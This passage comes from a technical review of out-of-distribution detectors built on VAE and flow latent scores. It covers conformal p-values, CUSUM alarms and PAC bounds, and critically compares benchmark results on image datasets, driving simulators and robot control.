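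The final alarm rule takes the detector further from the theorem. Ramakrishna and colleagues pass log M to a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) procedure:

S₍ₜ₊₁₎ = max(0, Sₜ + log Mₜ − ω)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. They chose a window of 20 frames, ω = 14 and τ = 100, tuning ω and τ based on the false alarms in trial runs. If every p-value in a full window is 0.05, S grows by 2.3 per frame and the alarm sounds after 44 frames. If every p-value is 0.01, it sounds after 4. The rule filters out brief disturbances, but it no longer uses α, so the false-alarm rate is an estimate from the trial runs and applies only to similar driving. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) lists both this detector and Cai and Koutsoukos's as having false-detection guarantees. That description fits a single, correctly computed p-value better than it fits the tuned alarm.

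Some methods combine dependent p-values without losing the bound. Gupta and colleagues use results by Vovk and Wang, under which twice the average of any set of valid p-values is a valid p-value, however they depend on each other. The Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K, also gives a valid p-value. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the averaging rule gives 0.04 and Bonferroni gives 0.03, while Fisher's method, which assumes independence, gives 0.0005. The difference shows how much of the apparent evidence can come from assuming independence. *CODiT* uses Fisher's method to combine p-values from several transformations of one video clip. The transformations are drawn independently, but they all act on the same clip, so the p-values may still be dependent.

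Another option is to combine the scores before ranking them. *iDECODe* adds up the scores from several transformations of an image and computes one p-value from the total. For driving, one could reduce each drive to a single number, such as its highest CUSUM value, and rank that number against those from other drives. Frames within a drive could then depend on one another in any way, but each drive would count only once, so an alarm at α = 0.005 would require at least 199 calibration drives.

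No rule for combining frame scores will help if each frame looks ordinary on its own. When Kaur and colleagues simulated a camera stuck sending the same image, the detectors of Cai and Koutsoukos and of Ramakrishna and colleagues both did poorly for this reason. *CODiT* instead trains a network to recognise whether a clip has been reversed, shuffled or sped up, and uses the network's error as the score.

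### Reconstruction error as the score

Cai and Koutsoukos also use a VAE, but their non-conformity score is the reconstruction error. For each camera image, the detector draws N latent vectors from the encoding, decodes them, and computes the squared difference between each result and the original image. Each of the N errors gives a p-value. The detector computes the martingale from these p-values and passes its value to a CUSUM alarm.

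They tested the detector on a simulated emergency braking system, in which a neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car. They trained the networks on 8,160 images with a precipitation setting of at most 20 and used another 2,040 images for calibration. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The full test had 108 familiar episodes and 92 in which precipitation rose above 20.

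The comparison method was deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), which trains a network to map familiar images close to a fixed point and uses the squared distance from that point as the score. It produces one p-value per image, so N is the number of frames in its sliding window. These are settings that gave no false alarms and missed no unfamiliar episode:

| Score | N | Average delay (frames) | Median time per image (ms) |
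|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Reconstruction error | 10 | 18.7 | 37.4 |
| Reconstruction error | 20 | 18.5 | 75.2 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 13.3 | 2.2 |

All the delays are under a second, but at 20 frames per second a new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, so reconstruction with N = 20 is too slow for the braking system. The extra draws also bring little benefit. They are independent given the image, but because they all come from the same image, they aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence about whether it is familiar.

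There were no false alarms in 108 episodes, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.7% per episode at 95% confidence. Even that bound is optimistic, because the alarm settings appear to have been chosen using the same episodes.

The KL divergence to a Gaussian reference can be computed without the decoder or random draws, but reconstruction error can reveal features that the encoder discards, such as the rain in the two-feature example. In the driving simulation of Ramakrishna and colleagues, their KL detector raised the alarm after 12.6 frames on average and the reconstruction detectors after about 13. The networks also differed in β and in the number of latent variables, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

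A detector can also use both the KL divergence and the reconstruction error. If their p-values are 0.30 and 0.004, the Bonferroni method doubles the smaller one to give a combined p-value of 0.008, and the false-alarm bound still holds.

### PAC bounds on VAE encodings

A conformal bound limits how often a detector flags familiar inputs. In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran aim instead to bound the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts. They use a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, under which the error rate is at most some bound B with confidence 1 − δ.

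Prashant and Easwaran trained a VAE with 16 latent variables on 1,600 simulated driving images, all showing the same stretch of road in bright light without rain. The detector scores a latent vector by the density of 200 calibration encodings around it, and rejects the vector if the density is below a threshold set for a 2.75% rejection rate. To obtain the bound, they draw N latent vectors from the VAE's latent distribution and count the number r that the detector rejects.

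If it rejects none, the calculation is short. With a true rejection rate of B, the probability of no rejections in N draws is (1 − B)^N. Setting this equal to δ gives

B = 1 − δ^(1/N)

For 1,000 draws and δ = 10⁻⁶, B is 1.4%. When there are rejections, they use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count is likely to fall below its average. With L = ln(1/δ),

B = [r + L + √(L² + 2rL)] / N

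They then multiply r by 0.9725, reasoning that 2.75% of the rejections are mistakes. At δ = 10⁻⁶, they report a bound of 41% after 5 rejections in 100 draws, 5.6% after 436 in 10,000, and 4.33% after 43,235 in a million.

Because the count includes no unfamiliar images, B limits only how often the detector rejects the model's own samples. This is a kind of false-alarm rate, not the quantity the calculation was meant to bound. A detector that accepted everything would have r = 0 and, with a million draws, a bound of 0.0014%, yet it would miss every unfamiliar input. The impossibility result of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath implies that no method could give the intended guarantee without assumptions about the unfamiliar data.

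Reducing r causes another problem. As N grows, B approaches 97.25% of the observed rejection rate, so it eventually falls below the rate it should bound. For the million draws, the formula gives 4.31% (the paper's table has 4.33%), which is less than the observed 4.32%. Without the reduction, the bound would be 4.43%.

The observed rate is also well above the intended 2.75%. Calibrating on images from the VAE's training set can make the threshold too strict for new points, and so can letting each calibration encoding contribute to the density at its own position. The VAE's latent distribution may also differ from the distribution of the encodings, the same mismatch that affects the choice of reference.

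The unreduced formula is still useful for checking a finished detector. The engineer fixes the threshold and tests it on N independent familiar inputs that were not used for training or calibration. If r of them cause false alarms, B is an upper bound, with confidence 1 − δ, on the true false-alarm rate for that particular calibration set.

### A reverse-flow score for robot actions

Conformal ranking also works with flows, which map each input to a single latent point rather than a distribution. In *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) use it to decide when to correct a robot. An existing controller proposes a short sequence of actions, and they use a flow trained on expert demonstrations to test whether the sequence fits the current camera image. If it does, the robot carries out the actions unchanged; otherwise, the flow adjusts them first.

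The flow learns to turn Gaussian noise x₀ into expert actions x₁ along straight lines. On such a line, the velocity is x₁ − x₀, so subtracting it from the actions gives back the noise. For proposed actions a and learned velocity v, Sun and colleagues define

ẑ = a − v(a, 1 | image), S = ‖ẑ‖²

The 1 marks the end of the path, where the noise has become actions. The squared norm is minus twice the log-density of ẑ under the standard Gaussian prior, up to a constant. It corresponds to the terms in a VAE's rate that depend on the means, not the widths.

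A single step doesn't recover the true latent point, however. Training of this kind usually pairs noise and actions at random, in which case a finished action carries no information about the noise it was paired with. The best prediction of x₀ is then its average, zero, and a perfectly trained flow would return ẑ = 0 for every familiar action. A high score would mean that the network's velocity differs from the one ideal training would produce, and would be little evidence about the true latent position. Sun and colleagues use a midpoint step in their experiments, which evaluates the velocity a second time halfway back, so this argument applies only loosely to their results. The conformal guarantee holds for any score, whether it measures latent position or velocity error.

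Sun and colleagues compute the p-value with the +1, using held-out expert examples for calibration. To test the detector, they altered the actions of a nearly perfect controller in four ways. These are the averages over three simulated tasks at α = 0.005:

| Alteration | Share detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Previous actions repeated | 0.344 | 0.780 |
| Actions scaled by a constant | 0.931 | 0.988 |
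| Constant added to one dimension | 0.756 | 0.983 |

The detector flagged 0.3% of unaltered actions, within the intended limit of 0.5%. Scoring took 0.36 milliseconds. Repeated actions accounted for about 69% of the misses. Sun and colleagues point out that a repeated action can still suit the current image, so some of these misses would have been harmless.

The bound applies to actions and images that are exchangeable with the expert demonstrations. A weaker controller may move the robot into positions the experts never reached. The images are then unfamiliar too, so the detector may flag sensible actions at a rate above α.

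## Results on image benchmarks

Once calibration has set how often a detector flags familiar inputs, the number of unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on how well the score ranks them above familiar ones. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC on pairs of image datasets. Few papers report results for the KL term alone, because most compute it as part of the ELBO and report only the total, or combine it with other statistics.

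### The KL term on its own

Alemi and colleagues and Vasilev and colleagues, both in 2018, scored images by the KL term alone, with an alarm when it is high:

| Model | Reference | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck classifier | Learned mixture | FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 0.927 |
| VAE | Standard Gaussian | Nine MNIST digits | The tenth digit | 0.457 (average of ten) |
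| VAE | Standard Gaussian | Healthy brain voxels | Lesions | 0.773 to 0.812 |

These rows come from different tasks and shouldn't be ranked against one another.

None of the rows involves CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues all trained VAEs on it, but their main comparisons don't list the KL term as a separate score. The closest substitute is a baseline that Xiao and colleagues call latent Mahalanobis distance, which keeps only the part of the KL divergence that depends on the encoding's mean. The paper also describes a version that adds reconstruction error, so the baseline may not be purely latent. Its AUROC values, again with an alarm when the score is high, were:

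| Unfamiliar images | VAE trained on FashionMNIST | VAE trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.877 | 0.027 |
| FashionMNIST | – | 0.183 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.955 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | – |
| SVHN | 0.995 | 0.279 |
| LSUN (scenes) | – | 0.527 |
| CelebA | – | 0.576 |
| Single-colour images | 0.981 | 0.431 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.983 |

With FashionMNIST as the training set, the distance detects every unfamiliar dataset tested. With CIFAR-10, it detects noise, is close to chance on scenes and portraits, and rates digits, clothing and house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 itself. A natural explanation is that simple images produce encodings near the centre of latent space, while detailed photographs spread further out. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the result on MNIST to 0.973 but lower the result on noise to 0.017, so neither sign works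 for both.

The score also depends on which distribution the latent vectors are compared with. Li and colleagues drew latent vectors for familiar and unfamiliar images and plotted their log-density under the standard Gaussian prior. Contrary to their expectation, the familiar vectors were no nearer the centre for FashionMNIST against MNIST or for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They suggest that the unfamiliar vectors may even be closer to the prior. If so, a one-sided rate would probably do badly on both pairs, even though a distance to the training encodings can separate FashionMNIST from MNIST.

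The direction can also change with the size of the latent space. Huang and colleagues measured the AUROC of the length of the encoding's mean vector, another part of the KL term, in eight VAEs:

| Latent dimensions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 3,096 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.59 |

The paper doesn't name the unfamiliar dataset. If the threshold direction was the same throughout, as the table implies, a detector built on the 100-dimensional model would need the opposite sign from one built on the 3,096-dimensional model. An engineer could not determine which sign to use from the familiar data alone.

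### Scoring the parts separately

The ELBO adds the KL term to the reconstruction term, which largely hides the KL term's effect. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 VAE, photographs averaged 4.12 bits per dimension and house numbers 3.63. Over 3,072 pixel values, this difference gives house numbers an average score about 1,040 nats higher. A correction to the KL term would have to exceed this gap to reverse the average order.

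The KL term can also hide its own parts. Let v be the length of the vector of means, w the length of the vector of standard deviations and d the number of latent dimensions. The closed form then becomes

KL = ½(v² + w² − d) − Σ ln σⱼ

Suppose d is 100 and a typical familiar encoding has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each dimension and v = 8.66, which gives a rate of 69.3 nats. An unfamiliar encoding with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each dimension and v = 10.02 has the same rate, because the longer mean vector raises the rate by as much as the extra width lowers it. If familiar widths vary little, both v and w are unusual for this input, and a detector that checks them separately could flag it. Neither a one-sided nor a two-sided threshold on the rate would catch it.

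Density-of-states estimation, the method of Morningstar and colleagues, avoids such cancellation by keeping several statistics separate. It estimates how often each value of a statistic occurs in the training data, much as the density of states in statistical physics describes how many states a system has at each energy. The estimate uses either a smoothed histogram or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. The method needs no labels or unfamiliar examples and can be added to a trained model. It reached an AUROC of 0.998 on clothing against digits using five statistics together, so the rate's own contribution is unknown.

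Huang and colleagues use the same two-stage method with fewer statistics. Their likelihood path consists of the quantities a VAE computes to obtain its likelihood, which are the mean and width of the encoding and the decoder's output. For Gaussian distributions, means and variances are sufficient statistics, which means they keep all the information an observation contains about the distribution's parameters. Whole vectors would be too large for the second stage, so the method reduces them to the reconstruction error, v and w. It then fits COPOD, an outlier detector that measures how far a value lies in the tails of the training distribution.

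For VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, an ablation gave these AUROC values:

| Statistics used | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, mirrored | CIFAR-10, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| v | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| w | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| v and w | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The encoding alone separates photographs from house numbers well when the second stage can respond to both unusually low and unusually high values. This is the best evidence that a VAE's encoding contains a usable signal for telling this pair apart, although neither v nor w is the KL term.

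Adding the encoding to reconstruction error improves the score much less, by about 0.03 on both SVHN and CIFAR-100. Even this may overstate the encoding's contribution, because the last row replaces ordinary length with two other norms, one sensitive to how many entries are large and one to the largest few. With ordinary length, all three statistics together scored 0.96 on SVHN, the same as reconstruction error alone. The paper doesn't state which norms the single-statistic rows use.

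VAEs reconstruct house numbers well, so the high score for reconstruction error looks odd. Presumably the errors are unusually low, and a detector that flags both unusually high and unusually low values can catch them.

Huang and colleagues also sorted images into four cases, by whether the two datasets overlapped in latent length and in reconstruction error. Where only the latent lengths were separate, v scored 0.74 and reconstruction error scored 0.98, although one would expect v to do best there. The combination scored at least 0.99 in all four cases, but apparently not for the reason that the sorting was meant to illustrate.

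A second version uses two VAEs. The first supplies v and w, and has thousands of latent dimensions to make the encoder less likely to map different images to the same place. The second supplies the reconstruction error, and has at most five latent dimensions, which should make it fail to reproduce anything outside its training data. The results don't justify the second network. The pair scored 0.65 on upside-down CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.61 for the single model, but 0.95 on clothing against digits, where the single model scored 1.00.

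### One divergence per layer

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables. The lower layers are close to the pixels and tend to carry texture and other local detail. The upper layers tend to carry the overall content. With two layers, the model draws z₂ from a prior, draws z₁ from a distribution that depends on z₂, and then generates the image. The ELBO contains one KL term per layer:

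L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z₂|x) ‖ p(z₂)) − E[KL(q(z₁|z₂, x) ‖ p(z₁|z₂))]

The lower layer's reference is a prediction from the upper layer, much like how a world model compares each observation with a prediction based on the past.

Havtorn and colleagues showed in 2021 that low-level detail dominates the likelihood of such models. A house number can therefore get a high likelihood because its edges and smooth patches are easy to model, even if the upper layers have never encoded anything like it. Their remedy computes a second bound, L′, in which only the upper layers see the image. The encoder supplies z₂, but z₁ comes from the model's own prediction p(z₁|z₂). The score is the difference L − L′. With the factorisation above, it equals

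(reconstruction with encoded z₁ − reconstruction with predicted z₁) − KL of the lower layer

The upper layer's KL term appears in both bounds and cancels, so the score does not measure that layer's rate. It measures how much worse the model performs when it infers the details from the overall content.

In an invented example, with values in nats, a familiar photograph has a reconstruction term of −1,000 with its encoded details and −1,100 with details predicted by the upper layer. Its KL terms are 60 in the lower layer and 10 in the upper. The corresponding values for an unfamiliar image are −900, −1,200, 80 and 12. The ELBO is −1,070 for the photograph and −992 for the unfamiliar image, so it wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. Subtracting the bound that uses the predicted details and only the upper KL term (−1,110 and −1,212) gives scores of 40 and 220. The unfamiliar image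 correctly gets the higher score because the upper layer predicts its details badly.

Li and colleagues reran the method and got an AUROC of 0.984 on clothing against digits and 0.891 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the published figures of 0.98 and 0.89 that Huang and colleagues list. With the datasets swapped, the rerun scored much lower than the published figures. For a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it gave 0.642, compared with a published 0.99. For digits against clothing, it gave 0.805, compared with a published 1.00.

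This disagreement may be partly due to how many lower layers are replaced, since the user has to choose the number and the best choice can depend on the unfamiliar data. A later variant, which passes information to the upper layers through extra connections, did better in the rerun on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.942) but much worse when the two datasets were swapped (0.347).

### Refitting the encoding at test time

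Likelihood regret also starts from the ELBO, but compares it with a reference specific to each image. Xiao and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder's output for the test image by gradient steps until the ELBO stops improving. The score is the total improvement. It should be small for a familiar image, because a well-trained encoder's output should already be close to the best encoding.

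The score has a simple interpretation as a latent divergence. For a fixed decoder, the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO is KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), where p(z|x) is the exact distribution of latent values given the image. Refitting doesn't change log p(x), so it cancels. If q̂ is the refitted encoding,

regret = KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q̂ ‖ p(z|x))

The score, called the regret, measures how much worse the encoder's output is for this image than the best Gaussian encoding. For example, if the encoder returns a mean of 1.0 and the exact distribution is a Gaussian with mean 1.6, both with standard deviation 0.2, the regret is ½(0.6/0.2)² = 4.5 nats.

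Likelihood regret therefore misses an unusual image if the encoder happens to handle it correctly. The rate can still detect it, because the rate depends on where the encoder places the image in the latent space. In the one-dimensional linear model from the discussion of posterior collapse, the encoder is exact for every input, so the regret is always zero. The rate was 10.6 nats for an input five standard deviations from the mean, against an average of 0.83 for familiar inputs.

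The encoders of image VAEs evidently generalise badly enough to unfamiliar inputs for likelihood regret to be useful. In the main comparison of Xiao and colleagues, it scored 0.988 on clothing against digits, where the likelihood scored 0.201. For VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.875 on SVHN, 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN. Every method they tested was weak on CelebA and LSUN. Adjusting only the mean and variance, instead of all the encoder's weights, lowered the result on SVHN to 0.843.

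Refitting the decoder ruins the score. In the test of clothing images against digits, the AUROC fell to 0.189 when only the decoder was refitted and to 0.124 when both networks were. A decoder can learn to reproduce any single image, familiar or not. When only the encoder is refitted, the narrow latent layer limits how much the likelihood can rise.

The score changes little with β, the weight on the rate. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN stayed between 0.835 and 0.875 for β between 0.1 and 10. This is an advantage over a threshold on the rate, whose scale changes greatly over that range.

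Xiao and colleagues report that likelihood regret takes just under 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as their sampling-based estimate of the likelihood. By comparison, a camera running at 13 frames per second delivers an image every 0.08 seconds. The rate takes much less computation, so it remains attractive on small computers even where likelihood regret is more accurate.

### Changing the reference and correcting for complexity

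*Resultant* combines two changes to the ELBO. The first replaces the prior with a reference fitted to the training encodings. The second adds a correction for image complexity, which Li and colleagues measure by singular value decomposition, a way of writing an image as a sum of simple patterns in order of importance. They count how many patterns an image needs before the approximation error falls below a level typical of familiar images. If n is that count and n₀ is the reference count for the training set, the complexity term is

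C(x) = n/n₀ if n < n₀, and 2 − n/n₀ otherwise

With n₀ = 20, an image that needs 20 patterns gets 1, and images that need 5 or 35 both get 0.25, so images score lower if they are too simple or too complex. A scale factor makes the term about as large on average as the rest of the score, so it can outweigh a likelihood gap of a thousand nats.

Li and colleagues tested each change separately and reran other methods under the same conditions, which makes this the most useful comparison for judging what the latent term contributes. All values are AUROC:

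| Familiar → unfamiliar | Likelihood | New reference only | Complexity only | Both (*Resultant*) | Hierarchical ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.235 | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.878 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.077 | 0.244 | 0.818 | 0.883 | 0.523 | 0.349 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.756 | 0.401 | 0.705 |
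| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.572 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.712 | 0.671 | 0.616 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.642 | 0.948 |

The new reference accounts for most of the improvement on clothing against digits. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the complexity term accounts for most of it, and the new reference adds 0.067. On portraits against photographs, either change alone achieves nearly the whole improvement, so adding the new reference to the complexity term gains only 0.023.

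Other unfamiliar datasets show the same division. For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the new reference raised the AUROC on German traffic signs from 0.395 to 0.526, and the full score reached only 0.530. On textures, the new reference gave 0.434 and the full score gave 0.818. On Places365, a scene dataset, the figures were 0.574 and 0.683. The latent term helps most when complexity can't help, as with upside-down images. For upside-down portraits, it raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.857.

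Li and colleagues say the full score should never do worse than the likelihood, and in these tests it didn't. They justify the complexity term by assuming that C(x) is, on average, at least as high for familiar images as for unfamiliar ones. But familiar images vary in complexity, so their average C(x) is below 1. If every image in an unfamiliar dataset needed exactly n₀ patterns, its average would be 1, and the term would make that dataset look more familiar than the familiar one.

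A larger VAE does not remove the need for these corrections. When Li and colleagues increased the number of convolutional layers from 3 to 15, the likelihood's AUROC on the full training sets fell from 0.235 to 0.198 for clothing against digits and from 0.249 to 0.240 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

### Diffusion models and newer flows

Diffusion models' likelihoods are no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than those of small VAEs, even though diffusion models generate much better images. One can treat a diffusion model as a hierarchical VAE with one KL term for each noise level. Li and colleagues trained one with 1,000 levels and got an AUROC of 0.180 on clothing against digits and 0.193 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Their ten-level model, which adds noise to a compressed code instead of the pixels, did even worse.

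Applying both *Resultant* corrections to the ten-level model raised its results to 0.859 and 0.950. The plain VAE with the same corrections reached 0.992 and 0.945, so the more elaborate model improved only the second result, by 0.005. Most of the second result comes from the complexity term, which scored 0.889 alone.

Detectors designed for diffusion models identify unfamiliar inputs better than the models' own likelihoods do. Huang and colleagues list two such detectors from 2023, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The likelihood path scored 0.99 on the same pair with a small VAE. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, one of the diffusion detectors scored 0.61 and the likelihood path scored 0.62. In this comparison, VAE statistics performed about as well as the diffusion methods of their time, at least on small images.

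More recent work focuses on the map between an image and noise instead of the likelihood. DiffPath scores the path a diffusion model takes between them, and the 2026 test by Bomatter and colleagues checks whether a flow's latent vector looks like a draw from the prior. Their test scored 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, practically the same as *Resultant*. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it scored 0.671 and *Resultant* scored 0.712. With the datasets swapped, it scored 0.910 and *Resultant* scored 0.756. These figures come from different papers, and differences in image resizing alone can change results on CelebA by more than these margins.

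VAE scores that include latent information thus remain competitive on some standard pairs, and they take far less computation than a flow or diffusion model. The KL term alone has not been shown to be competitive. Its one result on a standard pair, 0.927 on clothing against digits, is below those of density of states, the likelihood path, likelihood regret and *Resultant*, and it comes from a classifier with a learned reference. With a standard Gaussian prior, evidence on CIFAR-10 suggests that a one-sided threshold would often flag familiar images instead of unfamiliar ones.

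### Easy pairs and tuning on the test data

A file compressor can do well on several of these benchmarks. In the rerun by Li and colleagues, the complexity correction by Serrà and colleagues, used with PNG, scored 0.990 on clothing against digits and 0.757 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Xiao and colleagues got 0.946 and 0.912. Such pairs partly test whether a score responds to simplicity. For VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, the same correction scored 0.032 on random noise, which doesn't compress, so success on SVHN is weak evidence that the correction works on other inputs.

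Some benchmarks may have no right answer. Huang and colleagues found that all the methods with reported results scored between 0.50 and 0.53 on mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs, but these are still ordinary photographs, and users would usually not want a detector to flag them. CIFAR-100 is a fairer test because its classes are new but its image style is the same. The best result on it in their comparison was 0.62.

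Even the baseline scores differ between papers. On clothing against digits, Xiao and colleagues reported 0.201 for the VAE likelihood, Li and colleagues reported 0.235, and Huang and colleagues reported 0.87 using the same architecture as Xiao and colleagues. An improvement over the likelihood in one paper therefore can't be added to a baseline from another.

Tuning on the unfamiliar data is harder to correct for. Huang and colleagues trained VAEs with ten latent sizes and several training objectives, then reported the best test AUROC, which they describe as the convention in earlier work. In their table of eight latent sizes, scoring inputs by the length of the mean vector gives an average AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, and 0.76 for the best model. An engineer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't pick the best model this way, and should expect an AUROC nearer the average.

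The two-VAE version of the method allows even more choice, because it pairs one of three large models with one of three small ones. The number of replaced layers in a hierarchical VAE and the direction of a one-sided threshold can be chosen in a similar way. Under a stricter protocol, researchers would make all these choices using familiar data or one unfamiliar dataset, and report results only on other datasets.

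## Results in vehicles, robots and particle colliders

A detector in a vehicle or a particle collider has to rank inputs correctly and produce its score before a deadline. The KL score suits such systems because it needs only the encoder. However, the published tests are small, and timing and tuning affect some results as much as the score does.

### A driving detector with five latent dimensions

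Ramakrishna and colleagues recorded eight scenes of 750 images each in the CARLA simulator, with precipitation and brightness settings of at most 50%. They used 4,000 images for training and the other 2,000 for calibration. Their car drove at 0.5 metres per second and took 13 images per second. Each of the five test scenes lasted 20 seconds. One stayed within the training range. In the other four, conditions changed after two seconds: precipitation rose from 40% to 60%, brightness rose from 25% to 60%, both rose, or the car reached a road segment absent from the training data.

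Ramakrishna and colleagues wanted a disentangled latent space, in which each dimension responds to one feature of the scene, so they chose the number of dimensions and β to maximise the mutual information gap. For each feature, this gap is the difference between the two highest values of mutual information that any latent variables have with it, divided by the feature's entropy. The average over features is 1 if one variable fully determines each feature and the others reveal nothing about it. The best setting found by an automated search, 30 dimensions and β = 1.4, had a gap of 0.0018, so by this measure the latent space was hardly disentangled.

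They then selected dimensions by how much their KL varied:

1. Group the training scenes into a rain set (5%, 40% and 50% precipitation) and a brightness set (9%, 25% and 40%).
2. In each scene, compute every dimension's KL divergence from the prior for each image, and average the absolute change from one image to the next.
3. For each dimension, compute the variance of these averages across the scenes in a set, and keep the four dimensions with the highest variance.

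| Set | Selected dimensions (variance) |
|---|---|
| Rain | 2 (0.09), 25 (0.06), 0 (0.05), 29 (0.02) |
| Brightness | 25 (0.16), 0 (0.09), 20 (0.07), 2 (0.07) |

The two lists contain five different dimensions, and the detector's score is the average KL divergence across them. Dimension 2 also serves as a rain monitor and dimension 25 as a brightness monitor, each with its own conformal p-values, martingale and alarm. The system attributes a change to rain if the main and rain alarms both sound, and to some cause other than rain or brightness if only the main alarm sounds, as happened on the new road. The monitors responded as expected in the test scenes that Ramakrishna and colleagues plotted, but dimension 25 ranks second for rain, so the monitors separate rain from brightness only weakly.

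The second step of the selection measures fluctuation within a scene, so it could exclude a good dimension. Suppose a dimension's KL is always 1 nat in light rain and always 3 nats in heavy rain. The KL doesn't change between consecutive images in any scene, so the rule would never select this dimension, even though it would be an excellent rain monitor.

### Active or inactive dimensions

Ramakrishna and colleagues say the informative dimensions have means and log-variances near 0, as inactive dimensions normally do. Their selection rule doesn't depend on this description. A dimension fixed at the prior has zero KL for every image, so its KL can't vary and the rule would not select it. The five selected dimensions must therefore respond at least slightly to the training images.

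The selected dimensions may lie close to the prior in ordinary weather and move away from it in unusual weather. For example, a dimension with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.95 contributes only 0.05 nats to the KL divergence. If heavy rain shifts the mean to 2, the contribution rises to 2.0 nats. This dimension would be a good detector even though it carries very little information about familiar scenes, so "sensitive" would describe it better than "informative". However, VAE training doesn't guarantee that it will respond to heavy rain. The paper doesn't list each dimension's average KL, which would show how close the selected ones are to the prior.

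### Accuracy, delay and running cost

The paper reports the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags). It also reports minimum sensitivity, the lower of the recalls in the rain scene and the brightness scene. For three network settings, it gives results both with five selected dimensions and with all of them:

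| Latent dimensions, β | Dimensions in the score | F1 | Minimum sensitivity | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 1.4 (chosen) | 5 | 97.0% | 96% | 74 |
| 30, 1.0 | 5 | 95.8% | 63% | 75 |
| 30, 1.0 | 30 | 85.9% | 73% | 379 |
| 30, 1.2 | 5 | 94.9% | 71% | 75 |
| 30, 1.2 | 30 | 89.7% | 53% | 397 |
| 40, 1.0 | 5 | 84.7% | 54% | 79 |
| 40, 1.0 | 40 | 69.0% | 42% | 489 |

Selecting dimensions raised F1 in all three comparisons. It raised minimum sensitivity in two, but lowered it from 73% to 63% in the third.

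The printed definitions of precision and recall are swapped. This doesn't affect F1, which treats the two symmetrically, but it could affect the reported minimum sensitivity of 96%. If the calculation followed the printed formula, that figure is the lowest precision, and the detector could have caught a smaller share of the unfamiliar images. Each changed scene has 234 images after the change, and the alarm came after 12.6 of them on average. A detector with that delay and no other errors would have a recall of about 95% and an F1 of 97.2%, so the delay alone could explain nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect F1.

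The baselines were the distance-based deep SVDD and the reconstruction error of a VAE. Ramakrishna and colleagues also paired two copies of each, one trained for rain and one for brightness:

| Detector | Delay (images) | Time per image (ms) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, KL of five dimensions | 12.6 | 74 | 2.5 |
| Deep SVDD | 11.0 | 41 | 3.2 |
| Deep SVDD, pair | 11.2 | 43 | 6.4 |
| VAE reconstruction | 13.0 | 53 | 3.6 |
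| VAE reconstruction, pair | 12.9 | 57 | 7.2 |

The KL detector used the least memory but was the slowest, and it barely fits into the 77 milliseconds between images. Its slowness is surprising because the score needs no decoder. With β = 1.0, scoring 25 more dimensions added 304 milliseconds, or about 12 per dimension, although the formula has only one logarithm and a few multiplications. That time is evidently spent on something other than the formula, so the measured times are a poor guide to how quickly the score could be computed. The memory figures aren't directly comparable either, because the reconstruction VAE had 1,024 latent variables.

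A delay of 12.6 images lasts about one second, during which the simulated car travels half a metre. A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 29 metres in that time.

On the new road, the KL detector and its monitors ruled out rain and brightness as the cause with 46% precision, against roughly 1% for the baselines. Ramakrishna and colleagues counted a baseline's alarm there as false because the road had changed and the weather had not. The comparison therefore tests whether a method can identify the cause of a change, which the baselines had no means of doing for a new road.

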